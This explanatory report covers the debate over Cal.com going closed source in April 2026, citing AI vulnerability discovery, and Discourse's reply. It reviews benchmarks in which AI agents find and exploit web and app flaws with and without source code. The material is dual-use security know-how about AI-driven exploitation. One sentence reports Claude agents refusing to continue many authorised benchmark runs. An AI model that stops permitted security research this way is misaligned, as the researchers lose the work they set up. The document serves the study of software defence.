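# How the open-source community reacted to Cal.com's move to closed source in April 2026

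## What did Cal.com change, and what reason did it give?

Cal.com makes appointment-scheduling software and competes with the better-known Calendly. Its users publish a booking page, where other people pick a free slot. For about five years Cal.com was also one of the more visible open-source companies. Open-source licences let anyone read, use, change and redistribute a program's source code. On 14 April 2026 the company made its commercial product closed source, meaning that it now keeps the code private. It said AI had made public code too easy to attack. The decision set off a dispute over whether a company that holds other people's data can still safely publish its code, and whether security was the real motive.

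Bailey Pumfleet, the chief executive, founded Cal.com with Peer Richelsen, and openness was part of the pitch from the start. Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, which reproduces long passages from an interview by the technology site ZDNet, quotes Pumfleet's early claim that the limits of existing scheduling products "could only be solved by open source". In the README of its public code repository, *Cal.com*, the company called the product the open-source successor to Calendly and dated version 1.0 to 15 September 2021, so "five years" is a round figure. On a conference panel in May 2026, Pumfleet said the company's customers ranged from individuals to very large businesses and described it as having been "historically very open source". The blogger apenwarr (2026) published the transcript.

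The simpler way to use the software was as a hosted service (often called software as a service, or SaaS), which Cal.com runs on its own servers and customers reach through a browser or an API, an interface for other programs. Customers could also self-host, which means running the software on their own server and keeping the booking data there. Pumfleet's case for closing the code is mainly about the hosted service, because Cal.com itself holds that service's data.

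### Which code went private

Press reports disagree about what kind of code Cal.com had been publishing. ZDNet describes a move away from the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share its source. Holguin reported in *Cal.com is going closed source with a major shift*, on the software directory AlternativeTo, that the commercial edition had been "source-available", meaning that people could read the code but its licence restricted use or redistribution. Claw Times described the old edition as source-available under the AGPL, which makes little sense on the usual definitions, since the AGPL permits the use and redistribution that a source-available licence restricts.

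Under the terms in its old README, Cal.com followed the open core model, in which a company gives away a free open-source base and sells proprietary features on top of it. By the company's count, 99% of the code was under version 3 of the AGPL. The other 1%, in folders marked "/ee" for Enterprise Edition, was under a commercial licence. Roughly, functions for a single user were open, while those for teams and organisations were commercial. Anyone could read the "/ee" code because it sat in the same public repository, but the licence text that the blogger Mann quotes in *Cal.com* allowed only paid subscribers to use it in production. Mann notes that paid self-hosting started at 30 users.

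Each description is right about part of the code, and the AGPL part was by far the larger. Some of the confusion came from Cal.com itself. It had claimed on a company page, *The most public private company*, that all its source code was open source, which overlooked the enterprise folders. Then, in the release notes that told customers about the change (*Changelog*), Puac called the whole commercial edition "source-available". That is a fair description for a customer who pays for the enterprise features, but it leaves out that most of the underlying code had been fully open source.

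In *Moving to closed-source*, Keith Williams, the head of engineering, describes how the team separated the code. They kept a branch in a private repository in sync with the public one, compared the two to work out which code was commercial, and removed that code from the public copy. They then renamed the public repository Cal.diy and changed its licence from the AGPL to the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows almost any use, including in closed products. Williams lists twelve groups of removed features, including team accounts, automated workflows and single sign-on. The production code is now only in the private repository.

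| | Before 14 April 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Core scheduling code | Public, under the AGPL (open source) | Production version private; a community version stays public as Cal.diy, under the MIT licence |
| Enterprise features ("/ee") | Public, under a commercial licence (source-available) | Private, and absent from Cal.diy |
| Customers of the hosted service | Account with Cal.com | No change |
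| Customers who pay to self-host | Code from the public repository, plus a subscription | Invitation to the private repository |

The last row of the table matters for the argument about secrecy because an unstated number of outside firms still have copies of the code that Cal.com closed to the public. Puac promised customers who self-host the enterprise edition an invitation to the private GitHub repository, so they can still read the code they run. Businesses that want to start self-hosting have to ask the company's sales team, which can invite them to an on-premises edition. The company refers commercial users to that team in the README of Cal.diy, where it also warns against production use.

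The change did not affect copies that other people had already made. Forks of the old repository (separate copies that others can develop independently) remain on GitHub with the old README and licence terms. Outsiders can no longer see how the production code has developed since the change. The company says that code already differed greatly from the public version, with rewrites of authentication and data handling.

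### Pumfleet's argument

The announcement, Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, is short, and security is the only reason in it. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. **AI makes it cheap to search public code.** Breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a great deal of time, and people lack the patience to find everything. Now anyone can point an AI model at an open-source codebase and have it look for flaws systematically.
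2. **Public code is a blueprint.** Pumfleet compares it to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault": when they can see the whole structure, they find the weak points more easily.
3. **AI scanners disagree, so nobody can certify the code as safe.** A wave of startups now sells AI scanners, tools that use AI models to search software for security flaws. Each one turns up different flaws, and a company has no single reliable source for what is actually secure.
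4. **Customer data must come first.** Staying open would mean accepting a growing risk to that data.
5. **Therefore Cal.com closes its code.** Pumfleet concedes that this is "not a perfect solution" and hopes to return to open source one day.

Pumfleet's point about disagreeing scanners answers an obvious objection, that a company could run a scanner itself, fix what it finds, and stay open. Pumfleet says, in effect, that the company would never finish, because the next scanner would find something else. Cal.com had some experience of this. Strix, a company that builds AI agents for finding vulnerabilities, disclosed in its reply, *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), that it had been reporting flaws to Cal.com in the weeks before the announcement.

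But scanners will give conflicting results on private code as well. Closing a repository limits who can scan the source but leaves its flaws in place. The conclusion therefore holds only if attackers without the source code find substantially fewer flaws than attackers who have it, which Pumfleet takes for granted. Security testers call testing with full access to the source code white-box testing. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the running system and looks for flaws by sending it requests and watching how it responds. Moving to closed source limits outside attackers to black-box methods, so how much it protects Cal.com's customers depends on how good AI has become at using them.

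FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* called the plan "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Security engineers usually use the phrase as a criticism, though it fits best where secrecy is the main defence. In the announcement, Pumfleet presented closing the code only as one step among others to reduce risk, and did not describe the other steps.

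In the ZDNet interview, Pumfleet put the case more strongly, saying that a hundred times more hackers were now studying the blueprint. Cal.com also cited an estimate from Huzaifa Ahmad, the chief executive of Hex Security, that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. According to the blog WhyOps, Cal.com had published a guest post by Ahmad the day before the announcement, about AI finding flaws faster than teams can fix them. Neither number was based on a cited measurement, and both are best read as expressions of how worried the two men were.

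In the same interview, Pumfleet told ZDNet, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company." This reason differs from the one in the blog post because it concerns what the company is willing to spend its effort on. It would hold even if a firm with a larger security team could keep its code open safely, which helps explain why Pumfleet's conclusion need not apply to every open-source project.

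### Mythos Preview and the 27-year-old bug

The only outside evidence in the announcement is Pumfleet's statement that AI had recently uncovered a 27-year-old vulnerability in "the BSD kernel" and produced working exploits within hours. (A kernel is the central part of an operating system, and an exploit is a method or program for using a flaw.) Pumfleet did not name the AI model, which was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic had announced it the week before and at first gave access only to selected organisations.

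Pumfleet was also slightly wrong about where the bug was, since BSD is a family of operating systems with separate kernels. The bug was in OpenBSD, as Sourav Rudra noted in It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, and its developers have since patched it. The mistake does little to weaken the argument. OpenBSD has an unusually strong reputation for security, and a flaw that survived there for 27 years is good evidence that AI can find what human reviewers miss in public code. It is weaker evidence for closing a codebase, because a single find in an open project gives no comparison with closed ones, and this bug was fixed after it was found.

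Pumfleet's account suggests that Mythos Preview was not the trigger. He told ZDNet, in a passage quoted by Claw Times, that Cal.com had seen the problem coming anyway, and that it was already easy to find holes in an open codebase with earlier models such as Claude Opus. If so, the threat that moved Cal.com came from tools any attacker could already buy, not from a restricted model.

### "Open source is dead"

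The blog post is regretful, but the LinkedIn post that followed was blunter. FOSS Force reported that on Wednesday 15 April Pumfleet wrote "Open source is dead" and added that the company had never expected to say so. A commenter on the forum Hacker News remembered the same line from the founder's original post on X and thought it grandiose. Much of the anger over the following days was aimed at this slogan, which turns one company's decision into a judgment on everyone else's. It is also hard to reconcile with Pumfleet's statement to ZDNet that Cal.com still loved open source and would open its code again if the situation changed, though Pumfleet did not specify what change would be enough.

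Critics also often quote the announcement as saying that AI has made finding and exploiting flaws "near zero-cost", and that in such a world "transparency becomes exposure", but neither phrase appears in the blog post. The earliest known source is Strix's reply of 15 April, which attributes the first to Pumfleet and the second to Cal.com's side of the argument without saying where either appeared. They may come from the video that Pumfleet published with the post, or from social media. The ideas are close to what Pumfleet wrote, but the evidence for the exact wording is Strix's report.

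In a statement that Slashdot reproduces, Richelsen said that open-source security had always relied on people to find and fix problems, and that AI attackers were now taking advantage of that transparency. According to the blog rentierdigital, Richelsen added that any open-source application was at risk, and that its owners should make all of the code private, or at least the sensitive parts.

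## Why did Discourse say it would stay open source?

Discourse makes software for online forums. In April 2026, its co-founder Sam Saffron responded to Cal.com's announcement with a post on the Discourse blog, *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. Saffron agreed with Pumfleet that AI had made attacks easier, but said closing the code was not the answer, either for companies that sell hosted services or for the software industry as a whole.

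### A business much like Cal.com's

Saffron founded Discourse in 2013 with Jeff Atwood and Robin Ward, and the code has been public ever since. On its company page, *We help technology companies build communities that last*, Discourse reports more than 22,000 communities, over 950 code contributors and 80 staff, and lists OpenAI, Mozilla and NVIDIA among its users. It publishes the whole program under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to provide its source code under the same terms.

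Like Cal.com, Discourse sells hosting for software whose code anyone can read. According to its *100% FREE & OPEN SOURCE*, plans start at $20 a month, and Discourse runs the servers and handles updates, security and backups. If public code endangers users of a hosted scheduling service, it should also endanger users of a hosted forum, whose database holds private messages and email addresses.

Cal.com reserved some features for paying customers, whereas Discourse has only one version, all of it open source. Discourse's license, the GPL, also gives competitors somewhat more freedom than Cal.com's old AGPL did, because they can run a modified Discourse as a service without publishing their changes.

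On the same product page, Discourse promises not to "pull the rug" and presents the GPL as a permanent guarantee. The licence guarantees that people can keep using and sharing the versions already published. It is a weaker guarantee for future versions, because Discourse asks outside contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work. Discourse could probably close its later code, so it needs reasons to stay open.

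### Saffron's argument

Saffron concedes most of what Pumfleet said about the threat. In the months before the post, the Discourse team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on its own code, and found and fixed a very large number of latent security problems. Saffron also cites OpenAI's figures for its scanner Codex Security, which in a 30-day trial scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) in outside projects. It reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one serious finding per hundred commits.

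The disagreement starts with how much a company hides by closing its repository. A web application sends much of its code to the user's browser on every visit, including the JavaScript that runs the page, the format of requests to the server and some of the rules that check what the user types. Anyone can already inspect all of this, and AI makes that much easier. Saffron adds that AI models can find flaws in compiled programs and running systems without the source code, but the post gives no test or example of that. The point about compiled programs also has little relevance here because, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, companies that offer software only as a service never hand out the compiled program.

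The code on the server does stay hidden. Saffron calls this "some server-side implementation detail", which understates its importance. Many of the flaws that Discourse disclosed in 2026 were missing permission checks on the server. One from October, listed on stack.watch's *Discourse Discourse Open Source Discussion Platform*, let messages from a restricted chat channel reach users who had no permission to use chat. An attacker couldn't spot a mistake like that directly from the page's JavaScript, but might still find it through black-box testing, probably with more effort.

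Saffron then argues that public code lets the company's own team, its contributors and independent researchers all scan it with the new tools. If the code is private, attackers can still study the product from outside, but only the internal team can examine everything. Saffron concludes that closing the code weakens the defence without reducing exposure at all.

This goes too far, because attackers lose the source code as well, so exposure must fall somewhat. Closing the code hurts security only if the loss of outside help outweighs the gain in secrecy. Customers who pay to self-host Cal.com can also still read the code, so it is not limited to an internal team.

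Discourse's own experience gives this part of the argument mixed support. By Saffron's count, hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches. But the most concrete evidence in the post is a batch of 50 fixes from the company's own AI scans, and a company can run the same scans on private code. Saffron answers that public code creates "a useful urgency", because a team that expects strangers to read its code looks for flaws early, while a closed team may wrongly believe that nobody can look. That seems plausible as an account of how people behave, although a closed company could adopt the same habit. One reader on Hacker News replied that every company building products should have it.

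Saffron's post relies heavily on Discourse's 13 years of experience. Midway through, Saffron says the company has "not seen evidence" that public code made it less secure, but by the end he says 13 years of evidence show that openness makes it more secure. The first claim is modest and easy to believe, but the second does not follow from it, because there is no closed Discourse to compare with. Nearly all of those years also came before the change that worried Pumfleet. Those 13 years do show that a company can run a hosted service on public code for a long time, disclose its flaws and keep its customers.

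Saffron also cites defences that work whether or not the code is secret. Discourse isolates running code, limits how fast anyone can send requests, gives each service as few permissions as possible and uses a content security policy, which tells the browser which scripts a page may run. The disclosures of 2026 partly support this. Several of the flaws on stack.watch let an attacker insert code into a page, but the browser blocks that code on sites with the default policy. However, a flaw disclosed in August got around the policy and let a stranger without an account run code in visitors' browsers with one crafted request.

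In the post, Saffron also argues that Discourse owes openness in return to the open-source projects it depends on, such as Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the web framework Ruby on Rails. Discourse reports the flaws it finds in these projects and contributes fixes. On this view, Cal.com cannot claim to be grateful for five years of community contributions after closing its code. A reader could accept this argument and still agree with Pumfleet about the security risk. Saffron also suggests that business pressures lay behind Cal.com's security argument.

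### How Discourse scans its code

Discourse runs AI models over its whole codebase for several days in every release cycle. At the time of the post it used GPT-5.4 on a setting called "xhigh", and planned to use Claude Opus 4.7 next. Saffron describes the process in enough detail to set out as steps:

1. The system goes through the application's controllers one at a time. A controller is the piece of code that receives a particular kind of request, such as a login or a file upload, and decides what to do with it. Discourse has hundreds of them, and the model looks for flaws in each one separately.
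2. For each suspected flaw, an AI agent tries to prove that the flaw is real. It works in a container, an isolated environment that holds a complete running copy of Discourse, and writes an automated test that fails because of the flaw.
3. The process also produces a candidate patch.
4. If the agent has demonstrated the flaw, the finding goes into a queue for human staff, who check it and the patch. Discourse does not count the rest as security issues.

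One of the flaws disclosed in July 2026 shows what a failing test might look like. According to vuln.today's *Discourse*, a newcomer to some forums could gain access to staff-only posts by adding a group number to the sign-up request. A test for this would send such a request and check that the new account can't access those posts. The test would fail until the flaw was correctly patched, and developers could keep it to catch the same mistake if it came back.

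The second step partly answers Pumfleet's complaint that every AI scanner reports something different. Discourse does not have to decide which scanner to trust, because it accepts only findings that an agent can reproduce on a working system. That deals with false alarms, but it cannot show that the scan found everything. A model that reads one controller at a time may miss a flaw caused by how several parts interact, and the second step could discard a real flaw that is hard to reproduce. Pumfleet's worry that the next scanner will always find something else therefore still stands, although each round should leave less to find.

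Saffron reports that Discourse's latest monthly release fixed 50 security issues that the scans had found. Judging by the Discourse release calendar, this was probably version 2026.3.0 of 31 March. By comparison, Discourse lists 17 security fixes for a patch release of 26 February. Discourse's *CDCK 2025 Security Assessment* (2025), carried out by outside testers, listed two flaws in the web application, one of moderate and one of low severity.

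These numbers fit Saffron's view that AI scans now give better results than the third-party scans the company used to buy, but they do not measure how much better. The outside testers worked within a fixed period and left out some flaws that only administrators could exploit. Saffron did not say how serious the 50 were, or how many candidates the agents rejected.

Saffron estimates that a full scan would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's retail prices, or about $50 as part of a $200-a-month subscription. The post attributes the lower price to heavy subsidies. Discourse could probably keep scanning without them, because one full scan a month at the retail price comes to $24,000 a year, and the company had spent "tens of thousands of dollars" on third-party scans the year before. A volunteer project would find it much harder to pay that, though Saffron notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer plans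 to many open-source companies and contributors. None of these figures includes the staff time needed to check findings and release patches.

Low prices also help attackers. If Discourse can scan its entire codebase for $50, a stranger might be able to as well, and the stranger needs only one flaw that Discourse has missed or not yet fixed. The post's argument relies on Discourse finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them. Saffron's figures are also good evidence for Pumfleet's first premise, that AI has made it cheap to search public code.

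### Forums that Discourse does not host

Discourse can patch every forum it hosts within hours, but people who host their own forums have to install updates themselves. Saffron does not discuss the risk that public code poses to these forums. Once a fix is in the public repository, anyone can study it to find the flaw, then attack forums that have not yet updated.

An incident a few weeks before the post shows how people can miss an update. On 19 March 2026 Discourse published an intermediate release, which it reserves for critical security fixes. Six days later a forum administrator complained on the company's forum, in *v2026.3.0-latest.1 has 33 security fixes, is already 6 days old* (2026), that it had looked like a "stealth release". Discourse had stopped posting releases in its announcements area, and the administrator's email notices had been broken for nearly a year. After a staff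 member passed the complaint on to the team, the company added a backdated notice, *March 19th 2026 intermediate releases* (2026), and said it meant to resume posting such notices straight after each release. It is unclear whether the release's 33 fixes are among the 50 that Saffron mentioned.

A critical flaw in Discourse from the summer shows how a public fix can help attackers. A user could give a login device a malicious name that ran code in an administrator's browser if the administrator impersonated that user and tried to delete the device. According to vuln.today, a test included with the public fix contains the exact text needed for the attack, though no public exploit was known. Discourse released the repaired versions on 30 June, but the vuln.today entry dates from 9 July. An administrator who waited for vulnerability databases to list the flaw before updating would have been exposed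 for more than a week after the attack text became public.

Attackers go after old flaws in forums that nobody has updated. For example, stack.watch lists a flaw in test versions of Discourse from around 2017, which the company fixed in a later test version. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks attacks on the internet, first saw evidence of attackers exploiting the flaw in October 2023.

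Cal.com's hosted customers would not have had this problem whether the code was open or closed, because Cal.com updates its own servers. Discourse's promise to stay open source is mostly for people who want to run the software themselves. Some of them pay Discourse to reduce the risk, through plans for large self-hosted forums that include early security patches.

### The bounty pause and the commercial interest

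Saffron says that Discourse's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws, works better because researchers can read the code. Saffron also discloses that Discourse has paused the payments, though the programme continues on the platform HackerOne. Saffron explains that bounties date from a time when flaws were hard to find, and that AI has made findings so plentiful that cash is hard to share out fairly.

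This is awkward for an argument that relies on outside researchers, since some of them will look less if nobody pays. Other organisations made similar decisions. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions, and HackerOne cited the growing volume of AI-assisted research. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also stopped paying, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Later in the year, TYPO3 (2026), a content management system, ended its public programme after using up the annual budget.

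All of these projects have open code and receive more reports than they can comfortably pay for. This suggests that outside help in finding flaws is worth less than it used to be. If a company can find most of its flaws with its own AI scans, it gains less from having more people look, and the shortage is of people to check reports and write fixes. Saffron may well be right that openness multiplies the number of defenders, but in 2026 Discourse was not obviously limited by the number of people looking for flaws.

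Publicly refusing to follow Cal.com was also good advertising for Discourse. Its product page tells customers they can audit every line of its code, and presents the open licence as protection against being locked in to one vendor. The page separately pitches Discourse to European organisations that want infrastructure under their own control. The company had also announced a return to a "profit-first operating model" in December 2025, in a review of the year listed on Saffron's author page. None of this counts against the argument itself, but a reader who trusts Cal.com's reasons less because they suit its business should trust Discourse's a little less too.

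### How readers responded

Most replies on Discourse's own forum were grateful, as one would expect from users of the software, and at least one came from an employee. One member pointed out that closing the source doesn't fix existing flaws in the code and stops the community from helping to fix them. Another asked why Cal.com still used open-source databases and operating systems if open source was dead. A third did not mind the decision but found the way Cal.com presented it extremely frustrating.

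The doubts on that forum were mild. One member wondered whether Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview mainly for publicity, and linked to a sceptical post by the security writer Bruce Schneier. The same member correctly pointed out that two paragraphs of Saffron's post make almost the same point. Another asked for automatic security updates for self-hosted forums, and was told there were good reasons against them.

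A Discourse-based forum for co-operative technology businesses had a thread also titled *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source*. One member there accused Cal.com of hiding instead of fixing an insecure product. Another said that both open and closed projects should assume criminals are already scanning their code, and should test it the same way.

Commenters on Hacker News were more argumentative. They debated at length whether Saffron could say that Cal.com was not acting in bad faith and also call security "a convenient frame" for something else. Several thought these could not both be true, because giving a false reason for a decision is bad faith. Others replied that companies dress up their decisions all the time, and that whether this is bad faith depends on the intent. Saffron does seem to be trying to accuse Cal.com while staying polite.

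Another commenter there doubted that open code is automatically safer and cited XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool in which an attacker had hidden a backdoor. Someone replied that people caught the backdoor partly because the project was open. A third participant compared it with the attack on SolarWinds, a closed-source vendor whose compromised updates reached many companies. Neither example settles much, because both attackers tampered with the software itself, whereas Pumfleet worried that people would find ordinary mistakes by reading the code.

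Another objection was that users of a hosted service cannot see what the company runs on its servers, so a public repository does not prove that the service uses the same code. This weakens the idea that hosted customers can audit the service themselves, but it does not affect Saffron's main argument, which depends only on outsiders finding flaws in code that the company uses.

Some of the hostility had little to do with the question. One commenter wished Discourse would close its source so that people would stop using it, then listed many complaints about its interface. Another dismissed the post as "bandwagon marketing".

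### Since April 2026

Discourse has stayed open source so far. In late November 2026, endoflife.date's *Discourse* page still described it as free and open-source software and listed new patch releases from 24 November. The company does not appear to have published a second set of scan results or announced that bounty payments would resume.

Stack.watch had counted 140 published flaws in Discourse for 2026 by late October, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and the previous high of 64 in 2023. Their average severity was 5.6 out of 10, close to the level of 2021 to 2024. A plausible explanation is that AI tools let people find flaws that had been in the code for some time, which would fit Saffron's account of the scans. Attackers could also have read the code containing many of those flaws before Discourse repaired it.

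## Does hiding the code protect a hosted service from AI attackers?

Saffron and Pumfleet disagreed about how much an attacker loses when a company hides its code, and neither measured it. Related tests by researchers suggest that AI agents do somewhat better with the source code than without it, but the gap is much smaller than the five- to tenfold one Cal.com quoted. The researchers attacked copies of software that nobody was guarding, though, so secrecy may protect a live service more than their results suggest.

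### Testing from outside

Strix made the critics' technical case on 15 April. Its AI agents examine running systems by sending requests, operating a browser and watching network traffic. Strix says they can find flaws in an application's logic and permission checks this way without seeing the repository. If so, making the repository private hides nothing that such an agent examines, and mainly keeps out well-meaning people who might have read the code.

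Strix says Cal.com assumes that attackers need to read the code to exploit it, but Pumfleet had claimed only that reading the code makes an attack easier. An agent that finds flaws without reading the code disproves the first claim but doesn't settle the second. To answer Pumfleet, Strix would have needed to compare how much its agents find with and without the code, and its post doesn't include that comparison.

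Strix was well placed to make one because it had spent weeks reporting flaws in Cal.com's platform. It withheld the details so that Cal.com could fix the flaws first, which is normal practice, but it also did not say whether its agents had used the public code to find them. If they had, the flaws would be evidence for Cal.com's argument.

The post also describes closing the code as a bet that an internal team can find flaws faster than many outside agents. That is true, but a company with public code makes a similar bet. It has more help finding flaws, but its attackers also know more about the code.

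### Compiled programs and hosted services

Other critics argued that AI can now work out what a program does from its compiled form, the machine code a computer runs. If so, keeping the source private would hide very little.

FOSS Force took its example from an article by Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of CIQ, the company behind Rocky Linux. The article describes a program for the Apple IIe home computer that was printed in 1986 as raw machine code, without source. A leading AI model reconstructed the program's logic, added labels and comments, and explained what the programmer had been trying to do. It then found a subtle bug in a routine that didn't check a status flag after searching for a line. FOSS Force credits Kurtzer with the experiment, but the passage it quotes describes what "he" did, so Kurtzer was probably writing about someone else's work.

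*CyberBinGym* (2026) tested AI agents on modern software, which provides better evidence than a very small printed program from 1986. The agents received compiled programs from before and after a security fix and had to find the flaw and exploit it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex identified the flaw in 45 of 50 tasks without a description of it, and produced a working exploit in 12. An average attempt cost about $33 and took two and a half hours. A second agent, Kimi, identified 32 of the flaws but exploited none. Codex did no better when given a description of the flaw, identifying 43 and exploiting 10.

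Having the versions from before and after a fix greatly narrows the search, because the difference between them helps locate the flaw. Still, the results suggest that withholding the source hides little if a company ships its programs to customers, at least once it has released a fix.

Cal.com's main product is a hosted service, so its users never receive the server program and have nothing to decompile. Several Slashdot commenters missed this in April and predicted that attackers would use AI to decompile the program. When others corrected them, one critic conceded the point but noted that Cal.com also has phone and desktop apps.

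Attackers can study those apps, and they can also study the code that Cal.com sends to every visitor's browser. The blog rentierdigital notes that this code is minified, which makes it harder to read, but not encrypted. It also describes mapping 27 undocumented endpoints (addresses where a server accepts requests) of the publishing software Ghost in 17 minutes through a browser. But knowing which requests a server accepts does not reveal how it checks permissions. So the decompiling examples that some critics relied on don't apply directly to Cal.com, which is a different kind of software. However, Cal.com shares its source code with customers who pay to self-host, and attackers could get it if one of those customers leaked it.

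### Hex Security's "5-10x"

The only figure Cal.com gave for the gap came from Huzaifa Ahmad of Hex Security, who estimated that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. Ahmad did not say whether "easier" meant cheaper, faster or more likely to succeed. In the same quotation, Ahmad said that companies with open code would have to close it or risk customer data.

Ahmad gave a much smaller number in *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, the guest post of about 13 April on Cal.com's blog. Hex had run its agents on the XBOW validation suite, a public set of deliberately vulnerable web applications, and they detected about 20% more with the source code than in black-box tests. The figure of five to ten does not appear in the post.

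Both numbers could be right, since an agent with the source might find only a fifth more flaws but find each in a tenth of the time. But Ahmad gave no timings or costs. The post also leaves out which models Hex used, how many times it ran the test, and whether "20%" means a fifth more flaws or 20 percentage points.

Most of the post is about a larger set of tests on the live systems of 28 companies. Over 90 days, Hex's agents found roughly 2,000 flaws, 829 of them critical or high-severity, and 65% of scans found at least one critical flaw. Ahmad reports seeing the same advantage from source code in these tests, but does not quantify it or separate companies with open code from those with closed code.

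The most common kind of flaw, with 177 findings, let an attacker see or change other users' data. Another 105 findings were sensitive functions that did not require a login. Flaws like these show up in how an application behaves, so an agent has a fair chance of finding them without the source code.

The post is also more cautious than the quotation, which on its own reads as if Hex recommended closing the code. Ahmad wrote that closed source "doesn't make you safe by default" and that the lesson was not about choosing between open and closed code.

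Hex and Strix both sell automated security testing. Y Combinator's *Hex Security* says that Hex runs continuous AI penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems. Strix ended its post by inviting readers to try its product. Hex supplied Cal.com with its most alarming number and Strix told Cal.com it was wrong, but both advised readers to have AI agents test their software continuously.

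### How well agents do on the same suite without the code

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), an independent study of the XBOW suite, helps put Hex's 20% in context. The researchers gave general coding agents the web address of each of the suite's 104 applications, but no source code. Each application held random hidden text that an agent could reach only by exploiting a flaw, so the researchers could tell for certain whether an attack had succeeded.

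Codex solved 67.3% of the tasks on average with OpenAI's GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Over two attempts, it solved 99 of the 104 tasks with GPT-5.5, at an average cost of 67 cents per task and a median run time of under a minute. The agent had no special security tools, and when the researchers added security instructions to the GPT-5 version, it solved fewer tasks. This suggests that attackers need less expertise than before.

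With scores this high, the suite cannot show a large advantage for source code. An agent that already solves 67.3% of the tasks could solve at most 1.5 times as many with the source. At 92.3% the limit is 1.08 times, so a 20% increase is impossible. Hex's 20% increase therefore probably reflects the models it was using and how hard the suite was for them. It is weak evidence about larger and better-defended systems, where the source might matter more.

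The 92.3% result also can't be read as the share of Cal.com's flaws that an agent would find from outside. Each application in the suite is a small puzzle that is certain to contain a flaw, whereas an attacker on a real service doesn't know whether there is one to find. The suite also has no active defences. It has been public for some time, so the models may have learned about its applications in training, and an agent that wasn't given the source code might still have known something about it. The researchers warn that the random hidden text does not rule this out.

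### Direct comparisons

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of Cal.com's argument because it compares the same AI agents on the same software with and without the source code. The test used 13 open-source Android apps, including Home Assistant and Nextcloud Talk, with a private copy of the server for each app that had one. Five agents had two hours per attempt to find and exploit a flaw. In some runs they had only the app as a phone would receive it, scrambled to make it harder to read, and in others they also had the source code.

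To score the attempts, the researchers wrote 495 automatic checks of what each app should guarantee, such as that one user cannot read another's files. An attempt succeeded if it broke at least one of these guarantees. This scoring could count previously unknown flaws, and the researchers reported 23 of them to the developers.

Each agent had two attempts at every combination of app and type of attack. The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 cases (28.8%) without the source code and 41 (32.8%) with it. Having the code made more difference to the variety of flaws they found, raising the number of distinct known flaws from 12 to 17. They found seven of those 17 only with the code, and two others only without it.

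In one type of attack, which was close to Cal.com's situation, the attacker had an ordinary account on the service and tried to affect other users through the server. Without the source, all five agents succeeded against the same two of the 12 apps that had a server, for 10 successes out of a possible 60. The study's totals imply 14 successes with the source, which is 40% more, but a difference of four could easily be chance.

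The study may understate how much server code helps an attacker. Judging by their names, several of the repositories held the Android app and not the server, so the agents may have had less server code to read than Cal.com used to publish. The two Claude agents also refused to continue in many of their runs, and their overall success rates were the same with the source as without it. The apps' code had also long been public, so the models may have remembered some of it in the runs without source. Zhang and colleagues warn that the apps are not a representative sample.

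Even so, if access to source code routinely made software five to ten times easier to exploit, we would expect a bigger difference. A fixed two-hour limit could hide time savings, but access to the code should still have produced more extra successes.

Other studies offer less direct evidence. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) describes MAPTA, a system that tested practice applications without their source code and real open-source projects with it. Because the targets were different, the results can't show how much the source code helped. According to Dhakal and colleagues, MAPTA solved 76.9% of the XBOW suite with GPT-5.

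In an earlier study, *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better when told what the flaw is. They set up copies of open-source web applications with 40 publicly known critical flaws. They gave agents the application's address and a list of goals, such as logging in as the administrator, and in some runs added the short public description of the flaw. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists lower figures for the same study, 10% and 12.5%, and notes that later auditors found problems with the original design.

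These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4o was far weaker than today's models. But over five attempts, an agent called AutoGPT did better without the description than with it, because it could find easier flaws than the one described. That result is still relevant because an attacker on a live service has the same freedom. An attacker needs only one flaw, and hiding the code may protect the subtle ones while leaving the obvious ones as easy to find as before.

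### Detection, and secrecy as one layer

Hiding the code also makes attackers easier to detect, a benefit these studies did not measure. Anyone can download a public repository and search it for vulnerabilities for months without the company knowing. Attackers without the code have to test their guesses on Cal.com's servers, where failed attempts may expose them and the company can record requests, limit their rate and block accounts that behave strangely.

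How much detection helps depends on how much an agent has to try. In the XBOW tests, GPT-5.5 used an average of about 23 commands per attempt, but a single command can run a script that sends a great many requests, so the figure is a poor guide to how visible the agent would have been. A real service is also much larger than one of those puzzles, so an agent would have to explore more. Detection probably slows attackers considerably if the service is well monitored, but hardly at all if it is neglected.

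Critics who replied with "security through obscurity" mostly left out the difference between access controls and software flaws. A Slashdot commenter argued that the phrase is about locks, which should keep intruders out even when everyone knows how they work. Software flaws, in this view, are mistakes, and hiding the code can make them harder to find even if the company doesn't rely on secrecy to control who gets in. A second commenter called closing the code a valid layer of defence among several, but doubted that it would make a practical difference for Cal.com.

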